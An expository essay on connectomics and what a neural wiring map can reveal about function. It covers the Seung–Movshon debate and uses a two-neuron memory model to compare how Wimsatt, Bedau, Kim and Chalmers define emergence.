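# Emergent properties of the connected brain and the limits of reductionist connectomics

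## Connectomes and what it means to read function from them

Connectomics is the branch of neuroscience that maps the connections of nervous systems. *The wiring diagram of an entire animal* (Winsor and Katz, 2025) compares the connectome, which charts every connection between an animal's neurons, to the genome, which holds all of its genetic information. The word "connectome" dates from 2005, according to Agencia SINC's *El conectoma avanza, pero el cerebro sigue siendo un sistema inabarcable*. Some connectomes, in worms and flies, record single contacts between cells, while others chart the thick bundles of fibres that run between regions of the human brain. How much of what a brain does could anyone work out from such a map? People often call whatever could not be worked out this way "emergent", but they mean quite different things by the word.

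### From cells to a matrix

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and, depending on what it receives, sends signals of its own. Signals usually arrive on branches called dendrites and leave along a fibre called the axon, often as brief electrical pulses called spikes, but neurons also connect in other ways. In *The connectome of an insect brain*, Winding, Pedigo and colleagues (2023) mapped the brain of a fruit-fly larva. Two thirds of the contacts ran from an axon to a dendrite, and most of the others ran from one axon to another.

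These contacts are synapses. At a chemical synapse, the sending cell releases a neurotransmitter, a molecule that crosses a narrow gap and makes the receiving cell more active (excitation), makes it less active (inhibition) or changes how it responds (modulation). The effect runs one way. At an electrical synapse, or gap junction, channels join the two cells directly and current flows between them, generally in both directions.

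To do calculations on a map, researchers number the neurons and fill in a square table, an adjacency matrix. Varshney, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, revised the wiring diagram of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. In row *i* and column *j* they put the number of synaptic contacts from neuron *i* to neuron *j*, with a zero where there are none. Here is the matrix for an invented circuit of three neurons:

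| From / to | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 12 | 3 |
| **B** | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A makes twelve contacts onto B and three onto C, B makes eight onto C, and C makes none onto either. Chemical synapses have a direction, so the table is not symmetric. Gap junctions go into a separate, symmetric table, where a single junction between B and C would put a 1 in B's row under C and another in C's row under B.

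Nearly every entry in a real nervous system's connection table is zero. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* reports 2,701,601 connections above a minimum strength among the 139,255 neurons of an adult fly's brain, which fill about one entry in 7,000.

The counts are cruder than they look. Varshney and colleagues gave every contact the same weight, whatever its apparent size. They gave no connection a negative sign, because electron micrographs of worm tissue do not show whether a synapse excites or inhibits. Where one sending site touched two cells, they counted both, because it was unclear which one received the signal.

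But a matrix also contains information about indirect connections. When the matrix above is multiplied by itself, the entry for A and C becomes 12 × 8 = 96, the number of two-step routes from A to C through B, compared with three direct contacts. This count does not measure the strength of those routes, but it shows why understanding A's effect on C requires looking at B.

### Scales and kinds of connectivity

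Seeing a synapse requires an electron microscope. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, ran seven of them for 13 months to image the brain and nerve cord of one male fly at a resolution of eight nanometres. Software then traces each cell through the stack of images. One kind, a flood-filling network, starts from a single pixel and finds all the other pixels of the same object (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). People then correct the tracing by hand, which is called proofreading and took about 44 person-years for the male fly. The largest volumes anyone can image this way are about one cubic millimetre, according to *A multi-resolution imaging and analysis pipeline for comparative circuit reconstruction in insects*.

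That rules out a whole human brain, so researchers map it with diffusion MRI, which measures how water moves through living tissue. Water spreads more easily along nerve fibres than across them, so software can infer the course of large bundles and estimate how strongly they link two regions. The scan does not show individual neurons, synapses, or the direction in which a bundle carries signals. The smallest unit of the image is usually a millimetre or two across, and a one-millimetre cube of mouse cortex contains some 500 million synapses.

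Researchers can derive a coarse map of a brain's connections from a fine one. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, condensed their synapse-by-synapse map of a female fly's brain into a "projectome", a map of projections between 78 regions. Researchers cannot reconstruct the fine map from the coarse one, because very many different arrangements of synapses would give the same totals between regions.

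Both kinds of map show structural connectivity, the physical connections (synapses or fibre bundles). Functional and effective connectivity come from recordings of activity. Functional connectivity is the statistical correlation between the activity of two neurons or regions. Effective connectivity is the influence that activity in one has on the other, over all paths.

Suppose that A drives both B and C in the three-neuron circuit. The activity of B and C will then tend to rise and fall together, so the two have functional connectivity, and they might well keep it even if all eight contacts between them vanished. To measure the effective connectivity from A to C, an experimenter would stimulate A and record C's response, which would combine input from the three direct contacts with input that arrives through B. Some authors confusingly call such responses "functional connectivity" too, although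 they are measurements of effective connectivity.

### Which nervous systems have maps

The first nervous system to be mapped was that of the worm *C. elegans*. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* dates the mapping of its 302 neurons to 1986, but a quarter of a century later Varshney and colleagues still found the published diagrams incomplete and inconsistent. They pieced together their own version from partial images of three worms, one of them male. The fly larva followed in March 2023 and the adult female fly's brain in October 2024. Other small animals also have complete maps, including the sea squirt *Ciona intestinalis* and the marine worm *Platynereis dumerilii*, both listed in *A Complex Network-Based Approach for Detecting and Characterizing Power Neurons in Drosophila*.

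*Cell* published the connectome of the male fly's central nervous system on 3 September 2026. It is the largest finished connectome by number of neurons. According to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), it is also the first to include a fly's brain and nerve cord joined through an intact neck, so researchers can follow a pathway from the eyes to the legs in one animal.

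Vertebrate connectomes are further behind. *Fish1* (2025) is a set of electron-microscope images of a week-old zebrafish larva, with automatic tracing and labels that mark many neurons as excitatory or inhibitory. Much of the reconstruction is left to other laboratories, and no fully proofread zebrafish map has appeared yet. For the mouse, *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, April 2025) maps a piece of visual cortex. Unlike most other connectomes, it includes both wiring and activity from the same animal. Before slicing the tissue, the team recorded the responses of more than 70,000 excitatory neurons to natural videos (*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*).

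| Nervous system | Published | Neurons | Synapses | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 1986 | 302 | about 10,000 | The Transmitter; Dorkenwald and colleagues |
| Fly larva, brain | March 2023 | 3,016 | 548,000 | Winding and colleagues |
| Adult female fly, brain | October 2024 | 139,255 | 54.5 million | Dorkenwald and colleagues |
| Adult male fly, brain and nerve cord | September 2026 | 166,700 | 125 million | MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology; Januszewski and Jain |
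| Zebrafish larva, brain and front of spinal cord (not fully proofread) | June 2025 | over 180,000 cell bodies | 30 million | *Fish1* |
| Mouse, 1 mm³ of visual cortex | April 2025 | about 60,000 excitatory | 500 million | *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* |

The human brain, with 86 billion neurons, cannot yet be mapped at this resolution. Heilbronner (2025), in *Mapping and Modulating the Human Brain*, attributes the absence of a full map to a lack of technology, not a lack of interest.

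Even the "complete" fly connectomes leave out many synapses. Berg and colleagues detected 312 million receiving sites in the male fly, but only 40.1% of the connections have a proofread neuron at both ends, which gives the 125 million in the table. The female map places 54.5 million synapses between identified neurons, out of about 130 million in that brain. The missing connections are mostly on small twigs of dendrite that nobody has attached to their cell. In the larva, where a quarter of the sites are unattached in this way, Winding and colleagues argue that the loss does little harm. A neuron usually contacts the same partner on several branches, so a lost twig makes a known connection look weaker and seldom hides a strong one. This argument is reasonable for strong connections but less reassuring if weak ones matter.

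### The Seung–Movshon debate

Ten years before most of these maps existed, the neuroscientists Sebastian Seung, then at MIT, and J. Anthony Movshon of New York University publicly debated how useful such maps would be. At Columbia University on 2 April 2012, they argued over whether the brain's wiring makes us who we are. Radiolab's *The Great Brain Mapping Debate* (2012) announced the event, which the radio host Robert Krulwich and the science writer Carl Zimmer moderated.

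Seung had answered yes to the question in the subtitle of his new book, *Connectome*. *Sebastian Seung's Quest to Map the Human Brain* describes the book's proposal to map all 100 trillion connections of the human brain. According to Hutton's *Brain Brawl*, Seung hoped a full map would let researchers see the traces of memories and perceptions in the wiring, along with the faults behind schizophrenia and autism, which he called "connectopathies". He was more modest that night, saying that mapping one cubic millimetre of mouse brain in his lifetime would be a big step.

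Movshon had nothing against gathering data, but he told the audience, "I just don't think the connectome is the way to do it." One objection was scale, since a connectome describes the contacts between one individual's cells, while the big questions are about regularities of wiring and activity that different brains share. He also doubted that seeing the substrate of a computation would reveal the computation. He cited Todd Sacktor's work on molecular switches in neurons and synapses. These switches may maintain memories, and a map of connections would miss them. According to NeuroDojo's *Brainbrawl round-up* (2012), he also fell back on the old analogy that you learn nothing about software by studying hardware.

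The worm was the awkward case for Seung because its wiring map was 26 years old by then and had not explained the animal. Seung replied that recording from worm neurons was technically hard. Zimmer answered that this shouldn't matter if Seung's hypothesis were true. That seems right, within limits. Poor recordings explain why nobody could check a prediction from the wiring, but not why there were so few predictions.

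NeuroDojo thought the moderators too dismissive of what researchers had learned from the worm's connectome, and added the horseshoe crab as another invertebrate in which working out the circuit had been useful. Haldan Keffer Hartline worked out how the light-sensing units of its eye connect, and found that neighbours inhibit one another, which sharpens the contrast at edges. The wiring explained the function in this case, but the crab's eye has only one type of photoreceptor, so most of what varies is which cells connect to which. The male fly, by contrast, has more than 11,000 types of neuron.

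Events have supported Seung's position on feasibility. The map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain was published thirteen years after the debate, with Seung as a co-author. The complete fruit-fly map, which Scientific American's *The Age of Connectome* once described as "success beyond most people's wildest dreams", now exists for both sexes.

Movshon's objection about scale has also lost some of its force, at least for insects. Where the female fly map overlaps with an earlier partial map of another female, Dorkenwald and colleagues report that the numbers of cells of each type and the strong connections largely agree. In the larva, Winding and colleagues compared the two halves of one brain. More than 95% of connections with ten or more synapses had a counterpart on the other side, but most connections with only one or two synapses, which make up two thirds of the total, did not. The adult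 fly's mushroom body, which it needs for learning and remembering smells, also varies a great deal between individuals. So individuals may differ in the very wiring that an account of memory would need. The mouse data come from only one animal.

His doubt about inferring computation from wiring is the one that remains unresolved, even though simulations built on the fly connectomes now predict some of the activity that physiologists record.

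### Three questions about reading function

Function here means the activity a nervous system produces when something happens to the animal, and the behaviour that follows. Reading function from a connectome means inferring this activity and behaviour without having recorded them first, though in practice researchers usually draw on some recordings.

Berg and colleagues, for instance, treated the connections of the male fly as pipes whose capacity depends on the number of contacts, and computed how much could flow from each sense to each group of muscles. In this calculation, a neuron named DNp44, which runs from the brain to the nerve cord, gets much of its flow from cells that respond to dry air and cells that respond to smells. The team suggests that it carries a humidity signal which smells may gate. This is a good hypothesis that came from the map, but it also relied on earlier experiments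 that established what the dry-air cells respond to, and the method ignores whether a connection excites or inhibits.

Arguments about such readings tend to run together three questions, and a "no" to one of them does not settle the next.

Function cannot be reliably read from one connection at a time. In the three-neuron circuit, the 3 in A's row is not enough to show what A does to C. If B inhibits C, then A excites C directly but inhibits it through B, and the net effect could be excitatory or inhibitory. Few people would defend reading connections singly, and Seung did not, since he argued for mapping all of them. An experiment showing that no single connection accounts for a behaviour therefore does not contradict his position.

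Seung and Movshon were arguing about what we could learn from the entire matrix. It contains every route from A to C, but it doesn't show whether B excites or inhibits, or how strongly B responds to a given input, so two circuits with identical matrices could do opposite things. Varshney and colleagues guessed that wiring is probably necessary for understanding function but may not be enough. If they are right, the missing information need not be mysterious or impossible to measure.

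The last question is whether function would follow if we also knew the physiology, including the sign and strength of every synapse, the response of every cell, and the chemicals that drift between them. For three neurons it clearly would, since anyone could calculate by hand what C does. For a whole brain, some hold that function would follow only by simulating every step, others that even a perfect simulation would not explain it, and a few that some properties would not follow at all. More mapping cannot decide between these views. Movshon's line about hardware and software could apply to this dispute or the one about wiring, depending on whether "hardware" means the connections or everything physical about the brain.

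## What makes a property of a neural network emergent

An emergent property belongs to a whole and not to its parts, but that condition is too easy to meet. A bicycle, for example, can carry someone to work, though none of its parts can. Philosophers add a further condition but disagree about what it should be, so two people who accept all the same facts about the brain may disagree about whether one of its properties is emergent. This disagreement can arise even over a circuit of two neurons, which is small enough to solve on paper.

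### Two neurons that store one bit

Suppose that two neurons inhibit each other. Each would fire at a steady rate of 1 (in arbitrary units) if left alone. Each loses *w* times the other's rate, where *w* is the strength of the inhibition. Firing rates cannot be negative, so each neuron heads for the positive part of what remains:

dr₁/dt = −r₁ + max(0, 1 − w·r₂)

dr₂/dt = −r₂ + max(0, 1 − w·r₁)

Time is measured in units of a neuron's response time. Each rate moves towards its target, faster when it is farther away.

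With *w* = 0.5, both neurons settle where r = 1 − 0.5r, at a rate of 0.667, whatever rates they started from. With *w* = 2, the balanced state, at 0.333 each, is unstable. If one neuron gets slightly ahead, it suppresses the other, which then suppresses it less, and the lead grows until one neuron fires at 1 and the other is silent. The pair settles at (1, 0) or (0, 1), depending on which neuron was ahead, and stays there long after the cause of the lead has gone, so it stores one bit. Overwriting that bit requires giving the silent neuron an extra drive of more than 1 until its rate overtakes the other's.

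The switch between the two kinds of behaviour comes at *w* = 1, and a little algebra shows why. Let *a* and *b* be small departures of the two rates from the balanced state. As long as both neurons are active, the equations become

da/dt = −a − w·b

db/dt = −b − w·a

Adding the two equations shows that the sum *a* + *b* changes at a rate of −(1 + *w*) times itself, so it always dies away. Subtracting them shows that the difference *a* − *b*, the lead of one neuron over the other, changes at a rate of (*w* − 1) times itself. These two multipliers are the eigenvalues of the system. A lead leaks away at a rate of 1 while the loop through the other neuron renews it at a rate of *w*, so it fades if *w* is below 1 and grows if *w* is above 1. With *w* = 2, a lead of 0.01 grows to about 0.2 in three response times, and with *w* = 0.5 it shrinks to about 0.002.

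The lopsided states appear at the same threshold. In the state (1, 0), the silent neuron's input is 1 − *w*, which keeps it silent only if *w* is at least 1. When *w* is exactly 1, every pair of rates that adds up to 1 is a resting state, so the circuit can hold any value between the two extremes.

If the connection from neuron 2 to neuron 1 is cut and *w* stays at 2, neuron 1 rises to 1 regardless of neuron 2, neuron 2 falls silent, and (1, 0) is the only resting state left. Cutting the other connection leaves only (0, 1), so neither connection holds half of the memory. A wiring diagram would not show whether the network has this memory, since it would look the same for *w* = 0.5 and *w* = 2. The value of *w* combines the number of contacts, the strength of each and the gain of the receiving neuron, which is how strongly its output changes with its input.

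### Wimsatt's four conditions

Is this memory more than the sum of two neurons? The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, starts from the opposite end and asks when a whole is nothing more than the sum of its parts. He calls a property of a system aggregative if it meets four conditions:

1. *Intersubstitution.* The property stays the same when the parts change places, or when equivalent parts replace them.
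2. *Size scaling.* Adding or removing parts changes at most the value of the property and leaves it the same kind of property.
3. *Decomposition and reaggregation.* The property stays the same when someone takes the system apart and regroups the pieces.
4. *Linearity.* The parts do not cooperate with or inhibit one another in ways that affect the property.

A property is emergent if it fails at least one of these conditions. Whether it does depends on how the system is divided into parts, because the same property can meet all the conditions under one division and fail one under another.

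The total number of synapses in a brain is aggregative if the parts are individual synapses. Moving a synapse from one neuron to another doesn't change the total, and adding one raises it by one. But if we divide the brain into regions and count only the synapses inside each, the regional counts add up to less than the total because they leave out the synapses that join two regions.

The two-neuron memory fails these conditions, with the possible exception of intersubstitution. If the only parts are the neurons, swapping them changes nothing, so the memory meets that condition. If the connections count as parts too, it fails, because we could rearrange them so that both run from neuron 1 to neuron 2, which would leave only one resting state. Removing a neuron abolishes the memory, but the size-scaling condition would allow it only to shrink. Neither neuron stores anything alone, and the interaction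 that creates the memory is inhibition.

A property can be aggregative without being additive. If one amplifier doubles a signal and another triples it, a chain of the two multiplies the signal by six in either order, which Wimsatt counts as meeting the conditions for aggregativity. But this only holds for ideal amplifiers connected in a row. Suppose the doubling amplifier cannot put out more than 10. An input of 4 then becomes 24 if the doubler comes first (4, 8, 24) and 10 if it comes second (4, 12, 10). Neurons also have limits, since they cannot fire at less than zero or arbitrarily fast, so their order and arrangement usually matter.

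On this account, emergence is compatible with reduction. Wimsatt's example is an electronic oscillator, made by connecting a coil, a capacitor and a resistor to a voltage source in the right way. None of the components oscillates alone, but a theory of the circuit gives the frequency and amplitude from their properties. In his 1997 paper *Aggregativity*, he writes that most scientists use "emergent" for properties that depend on how the parts are organised, whereas most philosophical accounts make emergence incompatible with reduction.

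The obvious objection to Wimsatt's account is that it makes almost every property emergent. In his table of examples, he counts only mass as truly aggregative. He accepts this consequence, and thinks it more useful to ask which conditions for aggregativity fail, and under which divisions into parts, than to call a property emergent. That seems a good approach for connectomics, where comparing a real network with one whose wiring has been shuffled amounts to an experimental test of intersubstitution.

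He also borrows a distinction from the biologist Richard Levins that matters more for brains than the label does. In a composed system, such as an engineer's circuit, we can work out the properties of each part by studying it in isolation, and then we only need to add how the parts are arranged. In an evolved system, the parts have developed together, and it may not be clear what they are. The two-neuron memory is a composed system because we stipulated how each neuron responds. A real neuron may respond differently inside the animal than in a dish. If it does, a complete list of parts and connections would give the wrong answer, even if every part had been measured separately. This doesn't rule out a reduction, but it means that someone has to measure the parts in place.

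### Anderson and Laughlin on building up from the parts

The equations treat the two neurons identically, but with *w* = 2 the circuit ends up in a state where the neurons differ. Physicists call this broken symmetry, and it is the central idea of *More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972). Philip Anderson, a solid-state physicist, accepted that one set of fundamental laws controls all matter, including our minds and bodies. He rejected what he called the constructionist converse, that someone who knew those laws could start from them and reconstruct the rest. He wrote, "Psychology is not applied biology, nor is biology applied chemistry," because he thought each level of size and complexity needs its own research.

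Some properties are stable only in systems that are large enough. The nitrogen atom in an ammonia molecule sits to one side of three hydrogens, but it moves to the other side and back some thirty billion times a second, so the molecule has no lasting up or down. A sugar molecule is big enough to keep its handedness. Similarly, random fluctuations could easily flip a memory stored in two neurons but would rarely flip one spread over thousands. More recently, Ganguli (2026) restated Anderson's point with the wetness of water and the conduction of metals, and extended it to living cells.

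Robert Laughlin, another physicist, applied this way of thinking to wiring maps in *Physics, Emergence, and the Connectome* (2014), whose closing paragraphs Bownds (2014) reproduced on MindBlog. He noted that biologists had the entire map of the worm and it still did not make sense. His explanation was that neurons "play", meaning that they deploy themselves somewhat haphazardly, remember the signals they receive and change the signals they send. Simple systems that interact by rules can build very complicated structures. The genome, he suggested, might just make a bag of tools and parts and tell them to go out and play. Trying to understand the brain from its connections would then be like trying to understand an economy by mapping its roads.

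Laughlin saw nothing supernatural in this. He compared the process to the weather, which can be deterministic and still impossible to follow in detail because small differences grow. He also compared it to cryptography, presumably because working back from the finished structure to the rules that made it would be like breaking a cipher.

I would not rely much on his evidence. The worm's map lacks the signs and strengths of the connections, which could make it baffling even if nothing in the worm's brain were unstable. Comparing synapses to roads also somewhat understates their role, since roads only carry trade, whereas synapses are a large part of how neurons affect one another. And the physics-based approach works for weather, which forecasters simulate from measured conditions and predict well for several days ahead. The remaining argument is that we may have to run the system, or a copy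 of it, to find out what it does.

### Properties that only a simulation can deliver

In *Weak Emergence*, Mark Bedau (1997) defined a large-scale state of a system as weakly emergent if it can be derived from the system's parts, but only by simulation. The simulation begins with the system's starting state and applies the rules for how the parts change to every part, step by step, including the effects of anything that enters from outside.

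His favourite illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A living cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Some patterns are easy to predict. A two-by-two block, for example, never changes because each of its cells has three living neighbours. But a five-cell pattern called the R pentomino throws out debris in all directions, and people had to run it to find out whether it would grow for ever. It settles into stable and blinking shapes after 1,103 steps.

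The definition concerns the derivations that exist, whether or not anyone has found them. Bedau argues that even a being that could calculate at unlimited speed would have to go through the steps. His later paper *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* adds that finding a shortcut for some class of systems would change which properties we think are weakly emergent, but not which ones are. He also allows for degrees of weak emergence, so a property might have a shortcut in principle that nobody could use in practice.

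By this standard the two-neuron memory is clearly not emergent, although by Wimsatt's it clearly is. We can simulate the circuit, but we don't need to, because a two-line eigenvalue calculation shows that there is a memory above *w* = 1 and none below. Bedau calls a property that can be calculated this way "resultant".

Showing that a property of a brain is weakly emergent requires showing that no short cut exists. Failing to find one is not enough, since short cuts are sometimes discovered later. Claims of weak emergence about particular brain functions are therefore mostly conjectures, though often plausible ones.

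The definition has also attracted objections from both sides. According to *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Epstein saw in it an attempt to keep a "mystery gap" between the small scale and the large, while Wilson and others have objected that "not derivable except by simulation" describes our knowledge, not the world. Bedau's reply to the second objection would be that the limit applies to any possible calculator, not just to humans. I find this convincing for the Game of Life, where the rules are exact. It is harder to apply to a brain, because a simulation always leaves something out, and what counts as a short cut depends on how much detail we want to predict. For example, in the variant of the game where birth and survival both require exactly two living neighbours, almost every starting pattern grows into a spreading mess. That general outcome is easy to forecast, but predicting the exact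 pattern takes a simulation. Similarly, the frequency of a brain rhythm might be easy to calculate when the timing of each spike is not.

### Kim's test: what does the property do?

Jaegwon Kim considered the length of a calculation irrelevant to emergence. In *Making Sense of Emergence* (1999), he wrote that complicated mathematics does not make a property less predictable. For him, emergence depends on whether the property can be reduced, and his account of reduction has three steps.

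One first defines the property by its causal role, meaning its causes and effects. Then one finds what fills that role among the parts. Finally, one needs a theory, stated entirely in terms of the parts, that explains how they fill it. His example is the gene, which is defined as whatever passes on characteristics from parents to offspring. DNA turned out to do this, and molecular biology explains how.

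The two-neuron memory is easy to reduce. To store a bit is to be in a state that a brief input can set, that outlasts the input, and that affects what happens next. Mutual inhibition with *w* above 1 fills this role, and the eigenvalues explain how, which leaves nothing else about the memory to explain. On Kim's view, this instance of the memory is this instance of the inhibition, with exactly the same causal powers. He doubted that the "self-organizing" phenomena in living systems are emergent in his sense.

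Kim left open the possibility of emergent properties. In *Emergence* (2006) he reconstructed what the British philosophers who popularised the idea in the 1920s meant by it, and found two conditions. The property must supervene on the parts, so that two systems with identical parts in identical arrangements cannot differ in it. It must also not be reducible in the way just described. The standard candidate is pain. Suppose we learn that whenever certain nerve fibres are active, a person feels pain. We can then predict pain from the fibres, but only by using the link we wanted to explain, and we still don't know why the person feels pain rather than an itch.

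He was also the best-known critic of the idea that such properties could cause anything. Suppose an emergent mental property M causes another, M*.

1. M* has a physical basis, P*, which is enough by itself to produce it. So M can only cause M* by causing P*.
2. But M has a physical basis too, P, and P is enough to produce M.
3. Then P already seems to be enough to bring about P*, and M has nothing left to do.

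Emergentists most want to establish downward causation, the influence of a whole on its own parts, but on this argument it is either redundant or mysterious. In the two-neuron memory, "neuron 2 is silent because the memory is set to 1" and "neuron 2 is silent because neuron 1 is inhibiting it" describe the same cause, so the problem does not arise.

Gillett has proposed a form of strong emergence in answer to the argument. The physicist George Ellis (2020), in a dispute with Carlo Rovelli about whether microphysics alone determines what the brain does, maintains that higher levels in biology have genuine causal powers. He thinks Rovelli's position looks stronger than it is if we ignore the difference between emergence across levels at one moment and emergence over time. Time does matter in brains, because current activity changes connections later. But the state of the two-neuron circuit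 also depends on past input, and every step follows from the equations for its parts. So dependence on the past can't be enough for downward causation in the sense that worried Kim.

### Chalmers and the case of experience

*Varieties of Emergence* (Chalmers, 2002) distinguishes strong from weak emergence. A phenomenon is strongly emergent if truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level, and weakly emergent if those truths are merely unexpected given the lower-level principles. This definition of weak emergence is looser than Bedau's, because something can be surprising and still have a short derivation. People who speak of the "emergent abilities" of language models generally mean something close to Chalmers's weak emergence.

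Chalmers thinks that conscious experience is the only clear case of strong emergence, for two reasons. A colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains could not work out what it is like to see red, and there is no contradiction in the idea of a world physically just like ours but without experience. If he is right on either count, the physical facts alone would not entail that a brain is conscious. He thinks a being with unlimited intelligence could deduce all other large-scale facts, including those of chemistry, biology and economics, from the complete physical facts, at least once it had been told about consciousness.

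Consciousness can be strongly emergent and still depend on the brain. Chalmers says that in our world the state of a person's brain probably does determine their experience, so an exact physical duplicate would be conscious too. But he thinks this link is an additional law of nature, beyond the laws of physics. On this view, a scientist could map every synapse, synaptic strength and molecule correctly, and even build a working copy that talks about its feelings, without explaining why it has any.

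Bedau called strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" and complained that its defenders kept citing the same two authors, in papers about twenty-five years old. He was mainly objecting to strong downward causation, though, which Chalmers's view does not require. Chalmers says he does not know whether strong downward causation exists, and that if it does, quantum mechanics is the most likely place for it. His view does require that experience cannot be defined by its causal role. Kim agreed, at least about the felt quality of sensations, but functionalists disagree because they define every mental state by its causes and effects. If a functional definition of pain captures everything there is to pain, Kim's three steps apply and pain is not strongly emergent. No experiment on wiring bears on this disagreement, because both sides would expect the same recordings.

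### Sorting the test cases

The table applies the definitions to six properties of nervous systems.

| Property | Wimsatt: depends on arrangement | Bedau: follows only by simulation | Kim: resists definition by causal role | Chalmers: strongly emergent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total synapse count | No | No | No | No |
| Hub neuron | Yes | No | No | No |
| Rhythm | Usually | Sometimes | No | No |
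| Two-neuron memory | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fly's heading signal | Yes | Unclear | No | No |
| Conscious experience | Presumably | Only if it follows at all | Yes, for felt qualities | Yes |

A hub neuron has far more connections than most neurons. Whether a network has hubs depends on how its synapses are arranged, since the same synapses could be spread evenly across the neurons. But finding a hub takes no simulation, only summing the rows of the connection matrix. I doubt many people would call hubs emergent, which suggests that dependence on arrangement is too weak a condition to match ordinary usage.

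Whether a rhythm is emergent depends on its source. In some circuits, a single cell fires in regular bursts on its own and drives the rest, so that cell keeps its rhythm when the circuit is taken apart. In others, no cell has a rhythm by itself and the loop produces it, as in the electronic oscillator. Whether Bedau's condition applies depends on whether the rhythm can be calculated without simulation. Theorists can calculate the frequency of simple loops directly, but a network of many dissimilar spiking neurons will probably have to be simulated.

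The fly's heading signal, the most interesting row, is a patch of activity in a ring of neurons in the middle of its brain. The patch moves around the ring as the fly turns, tracking the direction it faces. The patch persists in the dark, so it is a memory. In the standard explanation, neurons in the ring excite their neighbours and inhibit those further away, which allows one patch to survive. Because the ring is the same all the way round, the patch can rest anywhere on it. Like the two-neuron circuit at exactly *w* = 1, this larger circuit has a continuous range of resting states.

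Theorists can write down a formula for the patch in a perfectly regular ring, so it isn't weakly emergent there. A real ring has small irregularities, which should make the patch drift towards a few favoured positions. Researchers generally use simulation to find these positions and the speed of the drift, and they also test how well the fly's measured wiring supports the patch. The same property may therefore be resultant in the idealised model and weakly emergent in the animal. This is consistent because Bedau defines emergence relative to a particular set of facts about the parts.

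Wimsatt's and Bedau's definitions differ most clearly over consciousness. Wimsatt's would count consciousness as emergent if, as seems likely, it depends on how the brain is organised, but that would not settle whether it is reducible. Bedau's definition of weak emergence covers only properties that can be derived from the parts. Bedau admits that no one has yet been able to derive consciousness in this way, which might reflect our ignorance or might mean that consciousness is strongly emergent and therefore not weakly emergent.

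### What the word commits a neuroscientist to

Calling a brain property emergent nearly always means that no single neuron or connection has it. It usually also means that the property depends on how the parts are arranged, and often that people will need a simulation to work it out. None of these definitions implies that the property is independent of the wiring, and Wimsatt's requires that changing the arrangement would change the property.

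Much of the neuroscience literature that uses the word "emergent" needs only weak emergence. *Percolation may explain efficiency, robustness, and economy of the brain* describes its approach as "rooted in emergentism", but it uses percolation, the physics of how connected clusters form, to explain functional connectivity and other features of brain function from the fruit fly's connectome. It reports that this needed no additional assumptions. Whether or not that is true, the work is an attempt to derive function from wiring, which a strong emergentist would say cannot be done.

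Some neuroscientists use the term "strong emergence". Turkheimer and colleagues, for example, applied it to the free energy principle, a theory that treats the brain as a system for making and correcting predictions. Discover Magazine took them to mean that top-down influences are so strong that nobody could understand the lower levels without the higher ones. But influence from one brain region on another, or from a whole network on one of its cells, is ordinary causation. In the two-neuron memory, a loop through both neurons keeps each neuron in its state, which gives no reason to think the equations for the neurons are incomplete.

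Under any of these definitions, calling memory emergent is not a good reason to conclude that a wiring diagram cannot explain it. The two-neuron memory is emergent in Wimsatt's sense, and we explained it using the wiring and one more number. The better objection is that the wiring diagram does not include that number.

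## Why the same wiring can produce different activity

The two-neuron memory depended on one number that its wiring diagram left out. A real nervous system has a great many such numbers, which is the usual reason for doubting that anyone could read its activity off a connectome. Laid out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. A connectome fixes which neurons connect to which, and how many synapses join them.
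2. Activity also depends on whether each synapse excites or inhibits, how strong it is, the gain and speed of each neuron, the electrical synapses, and the neuromodulators present (chemicals such as dopamine that change how neurons and synapses respond).
3. The connectome does not fix these other quantities. Nobody has measured most of them, and some change from hour to hour while the wiring stays the same.
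4. Over the range these quantities can take in a living animal, they change the activity that needs explaining.

If all four steps hold, one connectome is compatible with several kinds of activity, and even a complete connectome isn't enough to determine which kind the animal has. People often leave out the fourth step, but the argument needs it, because if every plausible gain produced the same rhythm, it would hardly matter that nobody had measured the gain.

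### What a wiring map leaves out

Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, built models of three fly circuits and had to choose values for everything the connectome lacked. Liu's list includes how excitable each type of cell is, how strong a synapse is per contact, how fast cells add up their input, and how fast synapses change with use. With the items from step 2, the full list looks like this:

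| Missing quantity | What the map has | What the quantity affects |
|---|---|---|
| Sign (excitation or inhibition) | Nothing in the worm; labels on many neurons in the zebrafish | The direction of a connection's effect |
| Strength per synapse | A count of synapses | Whether eight contacts do more than two |
| Gain | Nothing | Whether two neurons can store a bit |
| Time constants (speed of neurons and synapses) | Nothing | Which of two neurons fires first |
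| Electrical synapses | An incomplete count, as they are hard to see in electron micrographs | Current that flows both ways, often alongside chemical synapses |
| Neuromodulators | At best the cells that release them | All of the above |
| Plasticity (change with use) | One snapshot | What the animal learns |

Synapse counts can be a poor guide to which connections matter for behavior. In the worm C. elegans, the touch-sensing neurons in the tail, called PLM, make 31 synapses onto 11 classes of neuron. Biologists killed cells with a laser and found that only one of those classes, PVC, is essential for the worm to speed away from a touch. PLM connects to PVC through only two gap junctions and two chemical synapses, so ranking the connections by size would not have identified PVC as the essential one.

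Another worm neuron, ADL, senses a pheromone. Its chemical synapses drive the worm away from the pheromone, and its gap junctions promote gathering with other worms. A map could record all these contacts correctly and still not show whether a given worm will avoid the pheromone or gather with others.

### One pair of neurons at two gains

The earlier equations for two mutually inhibiting neurons lumped everything about a connection into *w*. Here *w* stands only for the number of contacts times the strength of each, and a separate factor *g*, the gain, multiplies each neuron's output:

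dr₁/dt = −r₁ + g·max(0, 1 − w·r₂)

dr₂/dt = −r₂ + g·max(0, 1 − w·r₁)

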